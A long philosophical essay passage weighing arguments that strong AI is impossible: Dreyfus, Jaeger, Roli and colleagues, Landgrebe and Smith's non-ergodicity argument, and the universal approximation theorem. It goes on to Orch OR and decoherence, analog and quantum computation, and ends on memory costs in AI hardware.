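In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that a digital computer could in principle solve any problem, provided that "the data and the rules of transformation are explicit". He questioned where the rules would come from. He did not claim, as people often say, that computers would never play good chess.

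Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov, searched through possible moves and also drew on 700,000 stored grandmaster games. When a position had come up before, the program looked at which moves the players had chosen, how strong those players were and how the games ended, and gave the more successful moves a bonus. Martin and Williams call this a "neglected alternative" in Dreyfus's argument, because it used what experts had done instead of what they could explain. They see ChatGPT as a descendant of the same method.

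They also think the credit belongs to a partnership of people and machines, since human players produced the games. That is a fair description of Deep Blue but fits AlphaZero less well. AlphaZero, a 2017 program from the company DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games.

Dreyfus saw that neural networks were different from rule-based systems. He thought that skills were dispositions to respond to situations that need no representations in the mind, and he wrote that simulated neural networks share "crucial structural features" of this arrangement. So his argument about rules counts against hand-written systems such as Cyc and XCON, but has little force against systems that learn.

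Another of Dreyfus's objections does apply to neural networks. Any two things are alike in countless ways, so a network can learn its examples perfectly and still generalise from them in a way no person would. People's bodies, needs and upbringing make some similarities matter more to them than others. In *Making a Mind vs. Modeling the Brain*, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart wrote that intelligence "has to be motivated by purposes in the organism" and by goals picked up from a culture, and that neural networks therefore had "a very long way to go". This is a serious point about how much a network has to learn, but it doesn't show that no network could learn it.

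The sociologist Harry Collins also argues that culture limits what computers can do. According to *The Rise of the Machine* (Lowney, 2026), Collins accepts that science could in principle make bodily skills explicit, and thinks only the knowledge people share as members of a society is beyond algorithms. Lowney doesn't think self-driving cars prove either Collins or Dreyfus wrong. But a culture leaves records of what its members say and do, just as chess players do, and developers train language models on those records. Only testing the models can show how much of a culture they learn this way.

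Denning predicts that larger language models won't acquire humans' tacit knowledge. Yet he also expects neural networks to form tacit knowledge of their own that people can't read. If he is right, computers can use knowledge that nobody has stated, and he needs another reason why the human kind is out of reach.

### Jaeger's three differences

Jaeger looks for that reason in biology. He would rename artificial intelligence "algorithmic mimicry", and in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* he lists three ways living things differ from algorithms.

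One difference is that organisms make themselves. A cell's enzymes build the parts of the cell, including more enzymes, and the cell dies if this stops. Jaeger thinks an organism's goals begin with this need to keep itself alive. Nobody gave the cell that goal, whereas a program's goals come from the people who build or use it.

Organisms also have no division between software and hardware. The same program can run on many computers, but a cell's genes code for the enzymes that read those genes. The enzymes work only after folding into shape, and this folding depends on chemical conditions that the genes don't specify.

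The remaining difference is that an algorithm operates in what Jaeger calls a small world, where its code and data formats define every problem it can meet. An organism lives in a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading, and it has to work out what the problem is before it can solve it. Jaeger thinks no algorithm can do this, because searching for what is relevant requires a well-defined set of possibilities, and defining that set requires already knowing what is relevant. In *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues base their case against computational theories of the mind on this problem.

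Self-manufacture and the merging of software with hardware are real features of life, but Jaeger doesn't show that drafting a contract or designing a bridge depends on them. He accepts that programs can simulate self-producing systems and may outdo people at particular tasks. His conclusion about general intelligence depends on the claims that it includes goal-setting and that goal-setting requires self-manufacture. Other definitions of agency don't require self-manufacture. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) borrows a definition of an agent as, roughly, a system that would change its behaviour if it knew that its decisions affected the world differently. A system could meet that definition without making any of its own parts.

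Some theorists in Jaeger's tradition want a more testable account of agency. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) agree with him that manipulating symbols isn't enough for agency, but warn against treating agency as an "unexplained primitive". They distinguish agency from self-maintenance and from goal-directedness, and propose measurable signs of each that researchers could look for in cells and artificial systems.

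The problem of relevance seems more serious because it appears to affect any real-world task, but Jaeger's own example suggests an answer. A bacterium can tell nutrients from toxins using evolved mechanisms, without first defining a set of possibilities. A program can have such a mechanism too, either from its designers or from training. The regress shows that nothing can determine what is relevant from a completely blank start, and organisms don't start blank either.

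### Uses that nobody can list

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, claim to show that algorithms can't match organisms. They start from affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that a situation presents to someone with a goal. An engine block can serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a rack for wine bottles or something to crack coconuts on. Nobody could list all its uses in advance, because new goals and circumstances keep creating more. One use also doesn't follow from another, so you can't deduce that the block will crack coconuts from knowing that it makes a good paperweight.

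They also argue that an algorithm can only make deductions from the objects and properties its program defines. It can recombine these but can't discover a property that wasn't there from the start. They conclude that "Algorithms cannot jury-rig" and that no Turing machine can therefore be generally intelligent.

They think putting the algorithm in a robot doesn't help. They imagine a robot that has to open coconuts with only an engine block. By moving at random, it might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp. But how would the robot know that this matters, when so many other things it registers don't? If the task takes several steps and nothing signals progress until the coconut breaks, it can succeed only by luck.

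They are probably right that nobody can list the uses, but it doesn't follow that no algorithm can find one. A search needs a way to produce candidates and a way to check them, and neither requires a list of answers. The robot's program has to define motor commands and sensor readings, not uses for engine blocks. Anything the robot could do with the block is some sequence of commands, so its options include hitting a coconut against the corner, even if no programmer thought of it. The robot doesn't have to deduce whether the nut will break, because it can try it and see.

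Roli and colleagues answer a similar objection about deep learning by saying that the training set-up implicitly fixes the system's categories. But if "implicitly" covers everything a system could ever do or detect, people's categories are fixed too, because their nerves and muscles limit what they can do and detect. Roli and colleagues also grant that a program could deduce the coconut trick from general facts, such as that sharp, rigid corners break breakable things, but they don't count this as discovering a new use. By that standard, a person who knows the same facts and cracks the coconut hasn't discovered a new use either.

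The remaining difficulty is speed. Searching by random trial and error could be hopelessly slow, so a useful robot would have to learn from other objects which properties are worth trying. That requires a better algorithm, so the difficulty supports the weaker version of the sceptical argument. Roboticists have worked on this problem for years. *Building Affordance Relations for Robotic Agents* (2021) reviews systems that use affordances to help robots generalise, including one from 2007 that represents affordances as relations between objects, actions and effects.

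Roli and colleagues have some experimental evidence. In computer simulations of evolution such as Tierra and Avida, digital organisms can become parasites or predators, but the simulations always stop growing more complex at some point. Roli and colleagues attribute this to the programs' fixed categories, but it could also be because the simulated worlds are tiny compared with the Earth. The failure of these simulations also can't establish the paper's much larger claim that some behaviour of organisms is uncomputable. That would take a proof like the one for the halting problem, and the paper doesn't include one.

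*How Organisms Come to Know the World* also claims that an AI system's output depends entirely on its input, and that nothing the system does comes from the history of its own organisation. A commenter in the online discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* objected that a language model's weights are such a history. The toy digit reader supports this objection, since it gave different answers to the same 1 before and after training.

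The biologist Michael Levin counts work by Kauffman and Roli among the more thoughtful writing in this school, but he still rejects the dividing line. Evolution made minds by trial and error over a very long time, and in *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, Levin asks why engineers couldn't use the same techniques and add deliberate design. He also thinks people mistake the limits of their formal models for the limits of the machines themselves. But he largely agrees that the machines built so far are nothing like living things, so his reply leaves open whether present designs are good enough.

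Roli and colleagues concede more than their conclusion suggests. They allow that algorithms may yet give us AI systems with "quite impressive and general abilities". They also consider the possibility that no experiment could distinguish true agency from a sophisticated imitation, and admit that their argument might then have no practical importance. Their main answer is that their account of agency explains more about living things. That may be a good reason for biologists to adopt it, but a machine that could do all the work of a lawyer or an engineer could still do that work if biologists did not call it an agent.

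## Is the brain too complex for any program to reproduce?

Lucas, Dreyfus and Jaeger each looked for something that people can do and algorithms can't. Defenders of strong AI often answer with an argument from physics that covers every human ability at once:

1. The brain is a physical system.
2. A computer can simulate any physical system to any accuracy wanted.
3. So a computer could, in principle, do whatever a brain does.

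The middle step is the physical Church–Turing thesis. In the strict form that the physicist David Deutsch gave it in 1985, a universal computer operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every "finitely realizable" physical system. Deutsch showed that ordinary Turing machines cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems, so he proposed a universal quantum computer that could. This limitation matters little here because an ordinary computer can approximate a quantum one to any desired accuracy, though it may take far longer.

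Deutsch's principle is an unproved conjecture about all of physics, and physicists don't yet have a complete theory to check it against. Uncomputable behaviour is at least mathematically possible. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards described a wave that starts in a computable state and later reaches an uncomputable one, although the starting state is contrived and nobody has found one like it in nature.

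A materialist can therefore reject the simulation step. Commenters on the blog Astral Codex Ten point out that materialism implies only that some artificial device could do what a person does, which leaves open whether a computer could.

The brain proves that intelligence is physically possible, and any argument against strong AI has to account for that. A participant in the online discussion *What if Strong AI is just not possible?* asks what principle could forbid strong AI without also forbidding brains and computers.

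### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, propose such a principle. Jobst Landgrebe founded an AI company, Barry Smith is a philosopher, and both accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics. They kept the core of their argument in the second edition (2025). It goes like this:

1. An AGI needs an intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
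2. The only way to engineer one is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system's behaviour, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts it.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. So AGI is impossible.

They compare this conclusion to the impossibility of a perpetual motion machine and think it rules out even a machine with the general intelligence of a crow.

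A complex system, in their sense, is more than a complicated one. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, sets out the seven features they give:

| Feature | What it means |
|---|---|
| Evolutionary character | Parts and kinds of interaction come and go |
| Element-dependent interactions | Different kinds of part interact in different ways |
| Force overlay | Several of the basic physical forces act together |
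| Non-ergodicity | Averages over all possible states don't predict the system's path |
| Drivenness | A source of energy keeps the system from settling down |
| Context-dependence | The boundary with the surroundings keeps shifting |
| Chaos | Tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones |

Simon accepts that the weather and the stock market are fully complex in this sense. He is less sure about the brain, because researchers still debate whether a healthy brain is chaotic or only close to chaos.

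The argument is about whether adequate models are available, and Landgrebe and Smith write in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that it has nothing to do with speed or hardware. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models, so if nobody can construct an adequate model of a system, more computing power won't reproduce what the system does. *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024) quotes a definition under which an adequate model can be inexact, as long as its errors don't matter for its purpose.

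### Ergodic and non-ergodic processes

Landgrebe and Smith's 2026 paper relies mainly on non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average of a quantity over a single history approaches its average over all possible histories as time grows. For example, one die rolled ten thousand times and ten thousand dice rolled once both average about 3.5. A process is non-ergodic if the average over a single history never settles, or if there is some chance that it settles on a value other than the average over all possible histories.

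For example, suppose a machine randomly picks either a two-headed or a two-tailed coin, then tosses it forever. Across many such machines, half the tosses are heads, but anyone who watches a single machine sees only heads or only tails.

Landgrebe and Smith take a less obvious example from Ole Peters's work on economics. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth rises by 50% or falls by 40%. The average of the two factors, 1.5 and 0.6, is 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5% a round. But over a long run a typical player wins about as often as they lose, and a win and a loss multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, so the typical player loses about 5% of their wealth each round.

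Starting with $100, two rounds can go as follows:

| Result | Probability | Final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Two wins | 1/4 | $225 |
| One win and one loss | 1/2 | $90 |
| Two losses | 1/4 | $36 |

The average is $110.25, which matches 5% growth per round, but three in four players have lost money. After 100 rounds, a few enormous winners raise average wealth to about $13,150, while the median player has 52 cents and about 86% of players have less than they started with.

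The gamble shows how badly an average can mislead, but also that a non-ergodic process can be easy to model. The arithmetic above is a complete model, and someone who watched a few hundred rounds could work out the two factors and the odds from the data. Landgrebe and Smith concede that this case is simple but say it doesn't generalise to real complex systems. That may be true, but then non-ergodicity alone doesn't make a system impossible to model mathematically. Landgrebe and Smith don't prove that any other feature, or combination of features, does so either.

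### From the gamble to machine learning

Training lowers a system's average error on its examples, but developers want a low expected error on the cases it will handle in use. According to statistical learning theory, under suitable conditions, a system that does well on enough examples will probably do well on later cases, provided that both come from the same fixed probability distribution.

Landgrebe and Smith (2019) explain in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* that a spam filter learns from emails people have already sorted and works on new emails that resemble them. If spammers change their methods, the filter is no longer guaranteed to work. Landgrebe and Smith think that human behaviour and its surroundings are always changing like this, because both are non-ergodic. They conclude that no sample of human behaviour is ever adequate, since a program in use will always meet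 cases that its training data didn't cover. This is partly why they dismiss high scores on benchmarks, which are also fixed samples.

"Non-ergodic" doesn't always imply "different data". A program that has seen many of the coin machines can predict a new one perfectly after a single toss. The problem arises only for a program that has seen just one machine. But AI systems learn from the records of a single history, so the worry is fair.

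The more serious gap in the argument is that a program can succeed without a guarantee. The toy digit reader in the previous section recognised a damaged 1 that it had never seen, without any guarantee that it would. Learning can find regularities that still hold when conditions change. Astronomers worked out the law of gravitation from the motions of planets and moons, and engineers use it to steer spacecraft along paths that no planet has ever followed. Simon mentions DART, the NASA mission that hit an asteroid 160 metres across from 7 million miles away. The motion of three or more bodies under gravity has no general exact solution and can be chaotic, but NASA's approximations were good enough.

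A system can also cope with changes it can't predict if it measures their effects and corrects for them. Simon discusses the Watt governor, a spinning device that regulates the speed of a steam engine. It reduces the steam when the engine speeds up and lets more in when the engine slows down. By Landgrebe and Smith's own definitions the governor is a simple, predictable "logic system", yet it handles disturbances, such as changes in the engine's load, that nobody has modelled.

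### People live in the same world

People also have to act in a non-ergodic world after a finite amount of experience. Landgrebe and Smith accept this, writing that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence.

But the past does prepare people, through years of learning and a nervous system that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. If a finite sample of the past could never support competence in new conditions, people would be incompetent too. Since they aren't, something makes their competence possible, and Landgrebe and Smith need to show that no program can use it. They answer that a brain is a complex system and a computer is not, but they haven't shown that this difference is the one that matters.

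Simon takes the point further by distinguishing two meanings of "coping." If it means doing as well as someone with an accurate model of every complex system around them, then people can't cope. They lose money on the stock market, and they pack both sunscreen and an umbrella because they don't know what the weather will be. If it means muddling through with rules of thumb, then accurate models aren't necessary, and a computer might muddle through as well. Computer models are already the best tool people have for dealing with hurricanes.

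The computer scientist William Rapaport (*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, 2023) thinks Landgrebe and Smith hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. They want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, for instance, even though human drivers crash. They also warn that a machine with an inadequate model of language might answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question or miss a pun, but people do both. Rapaport also argues that anyone who acts has to ignore most of the world's detail, because trying to take it all in would leave a mind too overwhelmed to act.

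### The universal approximation theorem

Some defenders of neural networks appeal to a theorem that George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published in 1989. The theorem is that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any margin of error, however small, some network with a single layer of units between its input and output stays within that margin of the function for every input in the set. In the version usually quoted today, each unit can apply any continuous function that isn't a polynomial.

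The idea is easiest to see for a curve. A unit can act almost like a switch that turns on when its input passes a certain value. Two switches can make a bump if one turns on where the bump begins and the other cancels it where the bump ends. Enough narrow bumps of the right heights can follow any continuous curve as closely as needed.

If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, the theorem seems to imply that some network can reproduce it. Landgrebe and Smith rightly object that the theorem doesn't show how to find that network, or whether training on finite data ever will. The network could also be impractically large, much like the table of stored answers that Maudlin used against Penrose.

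Landgrebe and Smith also object that the theorem covers only fixed functions on limited sets of inputs, whereas living things face open and shifting conditions that may not define a stable function. This objection is less convincing, because a lot of changing behaviour becomes a fixed function once the input includes the circumstances and what has happened so far. For example, the right answer to "What day is it?" changes every day, but the rule "look at the calendar and report the day" stays the same. Simon thinks the theorem is a remarkable achievement that Landgrebe and Smith wrongly treat as a limit on neural networks. It is strong evidence that neural networks can represent intelligent behaviour, though it doesn't show that learning such behaviour is feasible.

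### Simulating a brain

Landgrebe and Smith also reject the argument from simulation. They point out, correctly, that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, but their main objection is practical. They claim that nobody can find out a complex system's equations and starting state, not that the system would be uncomputable if somebody knew them. A full quantum simulation would need the brain's Hamiltonian, the mathematical expression for its energy, which determines how its state changes over time. It would also need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles and a description of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information.

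No one will ever measure every particle in a brain, but a useful simulation may not need that much detail. It might need to model only the brain's neurons and the connections between them, which an anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) puts at 86 billion and 100 trillion. The reviewer doubts that even these numbers reflect the full difficulty, because one neuron contains about 100,000 types of RNA molecule and researchers have used whole artificial networks to imitate a single neuron. In 2023 nobody could yet model the behaviour of the roundworm *C. elegans*, although biologists had mapped all the connections among its 302 neurons. This is good evidence that a wiring diagram isn't enough. Nobody knows how much else is needed, and much of the chemistry inside a cell may make no difference to what the brain computes.

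Simon distinguishes copying one particular brain from building something of the same type. Forecasters can't predict which houses a given hurricane will hit, but they can simulate a storm that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, a program might be able to do a lawyer's work even if it couldn't predict what a particular lawyer will do. Unpredictability therefore matters much less for strong AI than for people who hope to upload their own minds.

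Landgrebe and Smith also object that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one path of a non-ergodic system and would still face the problem of forecasting an open environment. This objection seems to work against them, because the original brain faces that problem too. If its owner is intelligent despite it, an exact simulation connected to the same senses and muscles would have the same abilities.

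They also give a shorter argument in the book that a program can only ever model orderly systems adequately, because anything that runs on a computer becomes a process of the computer, which is an orderly logic system. Simon replies that this confuses a model with the thing it models. Orderly rules can also produce behaviour nobody can foresee. In Conway's Game of Life, each square of a grid turns on or off according to how many of its neighbours are on, and often the only way to learn what a pattern will do is to run it. Simon adds that training a neural network is itself non-ergodic, because it can get stuck in one region of possible weights and never visit the others.

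### Does a machine have to copy a brain?

These difficulties count against strong AI only if emulating the brain is the only way to build it. Landgrebe and Smith consider other routes in the book and reject them. In the 2026 paper, they argue that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system to function, citing the effects of intoxication and of neurological and psychiatric diseases. Those effects are evidence about how brains work, but they don't show that a system built differently would have the same requirements.

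Rapaport separates simulation, in which a machine produces the same results as a person by any method, from emulation, in which it also goes through the same internal steps. AI researchers mostly want the results. Human abilities vary widely, so a machine needs only to fall within the human range, not match a particular person. Deep Blue beat Kasparov and AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, both without a model of anyone's brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such systems are narrow, which is true of both programs. Their success shows that a machine can master one demanding skill without copying the brain, but leaves open whether the same holds for the whole range of human abilities.

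Simon compares the issue to the SP-1200, a drum machine and sampler from the 1980s that couldn't reproduce the fine timing of a human drummer. Musicians still made music with it. A critic who denied that it was music would have to show that music depends on the missing nuances. Likewise, someone who finds a difference between brains and programs still has to show that intelligence depends on it.

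Evolution is the hardest case for Landgrebe and Smith's third premise. It produced brains by variation and selection, without a mathematical model to predict what they would do. If building an intelligence required such a model, there would be no intelligent animals. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that their premise concerns only engineering, but then their argument applies only to engineers who work from a model of the brain, and people who train neural networks don't. Participants in *What if Strong AI is just not possible?* recall a circuit that a computer program evolved by trial and error. Some of its transistors seemed only to waste power, yet the circuit stopped working without them. The story is second-hand, but it illustrates how engineers can get a working device they can't explain.

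Landgrebe and Smith would also count a trained network as a model, a huge implicit one, which changes the meaning of their premise. Training might still produce a network with the right behaviour even though engineers have no theory of the brain. To rule this out, Landgrebe and Smith need their argument about changing data, which shows only that success isn't guaranteed.

### Three kinds of impossibility

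The claim that strong AI is impossible could mean that no computer could have human abilities even in principle, that nobody could build such a computer by copying a brain, or that nobody could build one in practice by any method. Landgrebe and Smith move between these claims, but their evidence supports some much more strongly than others.

Landgrebe and Smith define their main sense of "impossible" in the book by comparison with the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for reasons of pure mathematics. Rapaport objects that they never give such a proof. They argue that complex systems don't fit "any known type of mathematical model", which doesn't rule out an unknown type. When they consider future mathematics, they cite the pessimism of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, but Rapaport notes that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus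 either. The comparison with perpetual motion fails for a similar reason. A perpetual motion machine would break well-established laws of physics, but Landgrebe and Smith name no law that strong AI would break. By 2026 they had accepted that their thesis allows that a computer could in principle simulate a brain. So their argument doesn't establish premise 2 of the sceptical argument, that intelligence is not algorithmic.

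Their case against copying is much stronger. It may well never be possible to copy a particular person's brain exactly enough to predict that person's choices for years. A rougher simulation of a human-like brain is a different project. The worm's 302 neurons show only how far researchers still had to go in 2023.

Whether anyone can build strong AI in practice by another method is an empirical question. Landgrebe and Smith pose it well when they ask whether a learning system can acquire models that remain reliable while conditions keep changing. They are confident that it can't, but a related prediction of theirs has held up poorly. In 2019 they argued that training a machine to converse convincingly faced "insurmountable hurdles". They wrote that dialogue fits no known type of mathematical model, that there could never be enough data to cover its variety, and that speakers leave much of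 what they mean unsaid. Language models trained on a finite amount of text now hold convincing conversations on almost any subject.

One can still deny that these models have mastered dialogue in full generality. Landgrebe and Smith (2023) accept in *Why machines do not understand* that a machine can partially emulate the mind, as a forecast partially emulates the weather. But a partial emulation can be good enough for a great deal of work, and their argument includes no theorem that limits how good it can get.

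## Would a machine built differently do what present computers cannot?

Some people who doubt that present computers can become intelligent hope for a different kind of machine, such as a quantum computer, an analog network or a chip modelled on the brain. Whether any of these would help depends on what present computers lack. They might be unable to compute something that brains compute, or able to compute it only with impractical amounts of time and energy. Or they might match everything people do without understanding any of it. A new machine could solve one of these problems without solving the others.

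### Quantum computers

A bit in an ordinary computer is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a superposition, a state that combines the two. Each value has a number called an amplitude, and the amplitudes determine the probability that measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1. Two qubits have four amplitudes, for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and n qubits have 2ⁿ. A quantum program changes the amplitudes so that those for wrong answers mostly cancel out and a measurement probably gives a right one.

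An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer by keeping a list of its amplitudes and updating the list at each step. It can then calculate the probability of every possible result from the final list, to any accuracy. So a quantum computer can't compute any function that a Turing machine can't, and it can't solve the halting problem either.

The list gets very long, though. Ten qubits need 1,024 amplitudes, but 300 qubits need about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer doesn't have to write the list down, and for some problems this makes it much faster. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum method for factoring large numbers that takes far fewer steps than any known method for ordinary computers. The gain is smaller for finding one item in an unsorted list of a million, which takes about a thousand steps instead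 of a million. For many other problems, nobody knows of any gain.

Quantum computers also run algorithms, so they would not help if intelligence is not algorithmic (premise 2). They would matter for strong AI only if thinking depended on a quantum speed-up.

### Networks with infinitely precise weights

In the 1990s the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann and the mathematician Eduardo Sontag described a machine that really would go beyond Turing's. It is a recurrent neural network, meaning that the units' outputs feed back into the network as inputs at the next step. What such a network can compute depends on which numbers it can have as weights, as *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) sets out:

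| Weights allowed | What the network can compute |
|---|---|
| Whole numbers | Whatever a finite automaton can, which is a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape |
| Fractions | Whatever a Turing machine can |
| Any real numbers, with endless digits | Some things that no Turing machine can |

An example shows where the extra power comes from. If we number all possible programs, we can define a number whose first decimal digit is 1 if program 1 halts and 0 if it doesn't, whose second digit does the same for program 2, and so on. The number might begin 0.0110. Each digit has a definite value, but no program can print them all, since that would solve the halting problem.

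A network with this number as a weight could determine whether program 3 halts. It would multiply the number by ten and drop the digit to the left of the decimal point, leaving 0.110. Doing the same again would leave 0.10. Multiplying by ten a third time would give 1.0, and the 1 to the left of the decimal point means that program 3 halts.

The network only looks up an answer already in the weight. To set the weight, an engineer would have to know the answers beforehand. Training couldn't find the weight either, because a training program that starts from computable numbers produces only computable numbers. Such a weight might occur in nature by accident, but nobody could tell, since any measurement gives only a finite number of digits.

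*Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) reviews a variant in which the weights change over time. Such a network can match one with real-valued weights even if each weight is only ever 0 or 1. But something still has to supply the uncomputable information, which is now in the pattern of changes.

Noise is a more practical obstacle. Every physical part jitters, and if a weight is off by one part in a thousand, the digits after the third are useless. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in the 1990s that under common kinds of noise, a network of fixed size can do no more than a finite automaton. Maass and Sontag then proved that with ordinary bell-curve noise, it can't do everything a finite automaton can. For example, it can't reliably remember whether a long message began with a 0, because the noise eventually wipes out the memory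 of the first symbol.

Digital computers are noisy as well, but their circuits keep pushing each voltage back to the level for 0 or 1 before errors can build up, which is a large part of why engineers prefer them. A realistic analog machine may save energy, but it has less computing power than an ideal digital machine. The brain is noisy, so anyone who thinks it computes with infinitely precise quantities has to find some process in it that noise doesn't affect.

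### Penrose and Hameroff's theory of the brain

Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem doesn't establish that thinking is uncomputable, but he has also proposed where in the brain the uncomputable physics might be. He developed the proposal, called orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), with the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff. It concerns microtubules, hollow cylinders about 24 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape. Their walls are made of tubulin, a protein that can change shape. According to Orch OR, a tubulin molecule can be in a superposition of two shapes, and microtubules use these superpositions to compute.

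In standard quantum mechanics, a superposition collapses to a single state when someone measures it, and the outcome is random. Penrose thinks that large enough superpositions collapse by themselves. A mass in two places at once would curve spacetime in two ways, and he thinks this is unstable. By his estimate, the superposition lasts for a time t = ħ/E, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and E is the gravitational energy needed to pull the two versions of the mass apart. E increases with the amount of matter in superposition, so larger superpositions collapse sooner.

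*Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) reports that Hameroff and Penrose first chose a collapse time of 25 milliseconds, to match brain waves that repeat 40 times a second. That requires about 20 billion tubulins in superposition, or a few thousand neurons' worth. In 2014 they began to use much shorter times, such as a ten-millionth of a second, which requires about 10¹⁵ tubulins.

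The theory supports premise 2 only if the outcome of each collapse is neither random nor computable. Quantum computing in microtubules would not be enough, because a Turing machine can compute anything that a quantum computer can. Penrose expects a future theory of quantum gravity to provide the uncomputable element, but nobody has such a theory.

Most of the dispute has been about whether the superpositions could last long enough. When a stray particle bounces off an object that is in two places at once, it carries away information about where the object is. This destroys the superposition for all practical purposes, a process physicists call decoherence. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how long this would take in a neuron. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so a neuron that was both firing and not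 firing would have a million ions that were each in two places at once. A single ion's superposition would last about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds before a collision destroyed it. A collision with any of the million ions would destroy the neuron's superposition, so the time is a million times shorter, or 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

Tegmark calculated that a superposition of an electrical pulse travelling along a microtubule would last 10⁻¹³ seconds. Thought and speech take between a hundredth of a second and a second, so the superposition would be gone long before it could affect them. He added that a better-protected quantum process elsewhere in the brain wouldn't help much, because it would decohere as soon as it interacted with the neurons.

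Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, agreed that neurons are not in superpositions of firing and not firing, and pointed out that Orch OR never needed them to be. They also objected that Tegmark had analysed the wrong thing in microtubules. His pulse was in two places at least 24 nanometres apart, while in Orch OR the atomic nuclei in a protein shift by only about their own width, some ten million times less. The estimates differ enormously:

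| Estimate | What is in superposition | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | A neuron firing and not firing | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ seconds |
| Tegmark | A pulse in a microtubule | 10⁻¹³ seconds |
| Hagan and colleagues | The shapes of tubulins | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds |
| Hagan and colleagues, with shielding | The shapes of tubulins | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds |

The complaint about the wrong model is fair. But 10⁻⁴ seconds is still 250 times shorter than the 25 milliseconds the original Orch OR needs, and the longer estimate assumes that ordered water and a protein gel shield the microtubules. The shorter estimate isn't very secure either. Hagan and colleagues got it by correcting Tegmark's formula, and they think the correction violates an assumption he used to derive that formula. The newer version of Orch OR needs only 10⁻⁷ seconds, but it has to keep about 50,000 times as many tubulins in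 superposition.

Experiments now provide some evidence of quantum effects in microtubules. Ma and Wang describe measurements on microtubules outside the body in which energy from light travelled about 6.6 nanometres along the wall, farther than the usual classical account easily explains. Anaesthetics shortened the distance. Ma and Wang caution that most of the evidence comes from laboratory preparations rather than living brains.

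Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tested a prediction of the theory. After eight rats received a drug that stabilises microtubules, they took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under the anaesthetic isoflurane than before the drug. All the sessions on the drug came later, so the rats might have been getting used to the anaesthetic. Khan and colleagues estimate that this accounts for at most about 40 seconds of the delay. But four rats that never received the drug also became 69 seconds slower over a longer series of sessions, so a larger trial with a proper comparison group is needed.

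Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, cites such results as evidence for a quantum theory of consciousness. But Khan and colleagues didn't measure a quantum state. Even if the drug's effect is real, it shows only that microtubules matter for anaesthesia. Microtubules also carry materials inside neurons, so a drug that stabilises them could affect the brain without any quantum effect.

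Other physicists have tested the collapse itself. Particles that keep collapsing at random should jiggle, and charged particles that jiggle give off faint radiation. In *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021) looked for this radiation at the Gran Sasso laboratory, under a mountain in Italy. They found less than predicted by the simplest version of the model that Penrose and the physicist Lajos Diósi had each proposed. Physicists still argue about which other versions survive, and *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (2026) returned to the question.

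Even a positive result at Gran Sasso wouldn't have supported premise 2, because collapse is random in the model tested there. None of these experiments tests for anything uncomputable, so even if they all came out in favour of Orch OR, a computer might still be able to do whatever a brain does.

### Chips that work more like a brain

Different hardware could still cut costs substantially. In the usual von Neumann design, the processor has to fetch every number from memory before using it.

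Reading from memory greatly slows language models, because they use nearly all their weights for every piece of text they produce. A model might have 70 billion weights of two bytes each and run on a chip that can do a thousand trillion operations and read three trillion bytes every second. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, so the arithmetic for each piece of text takes 0.14 milliseconds. Reading the weights takes 47 milliseconds, so the processor is idle more than 99% of the time.

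Companies reduce the waste by serving many users at once, so the chip reads a weight once and uses it for all of them. Moving data also takes energy. The electrical engineer Mark Horowitz estimated in 2014 that fetching a number from a separate memory chip uses more than a hundred times as much energy as multiplying it.

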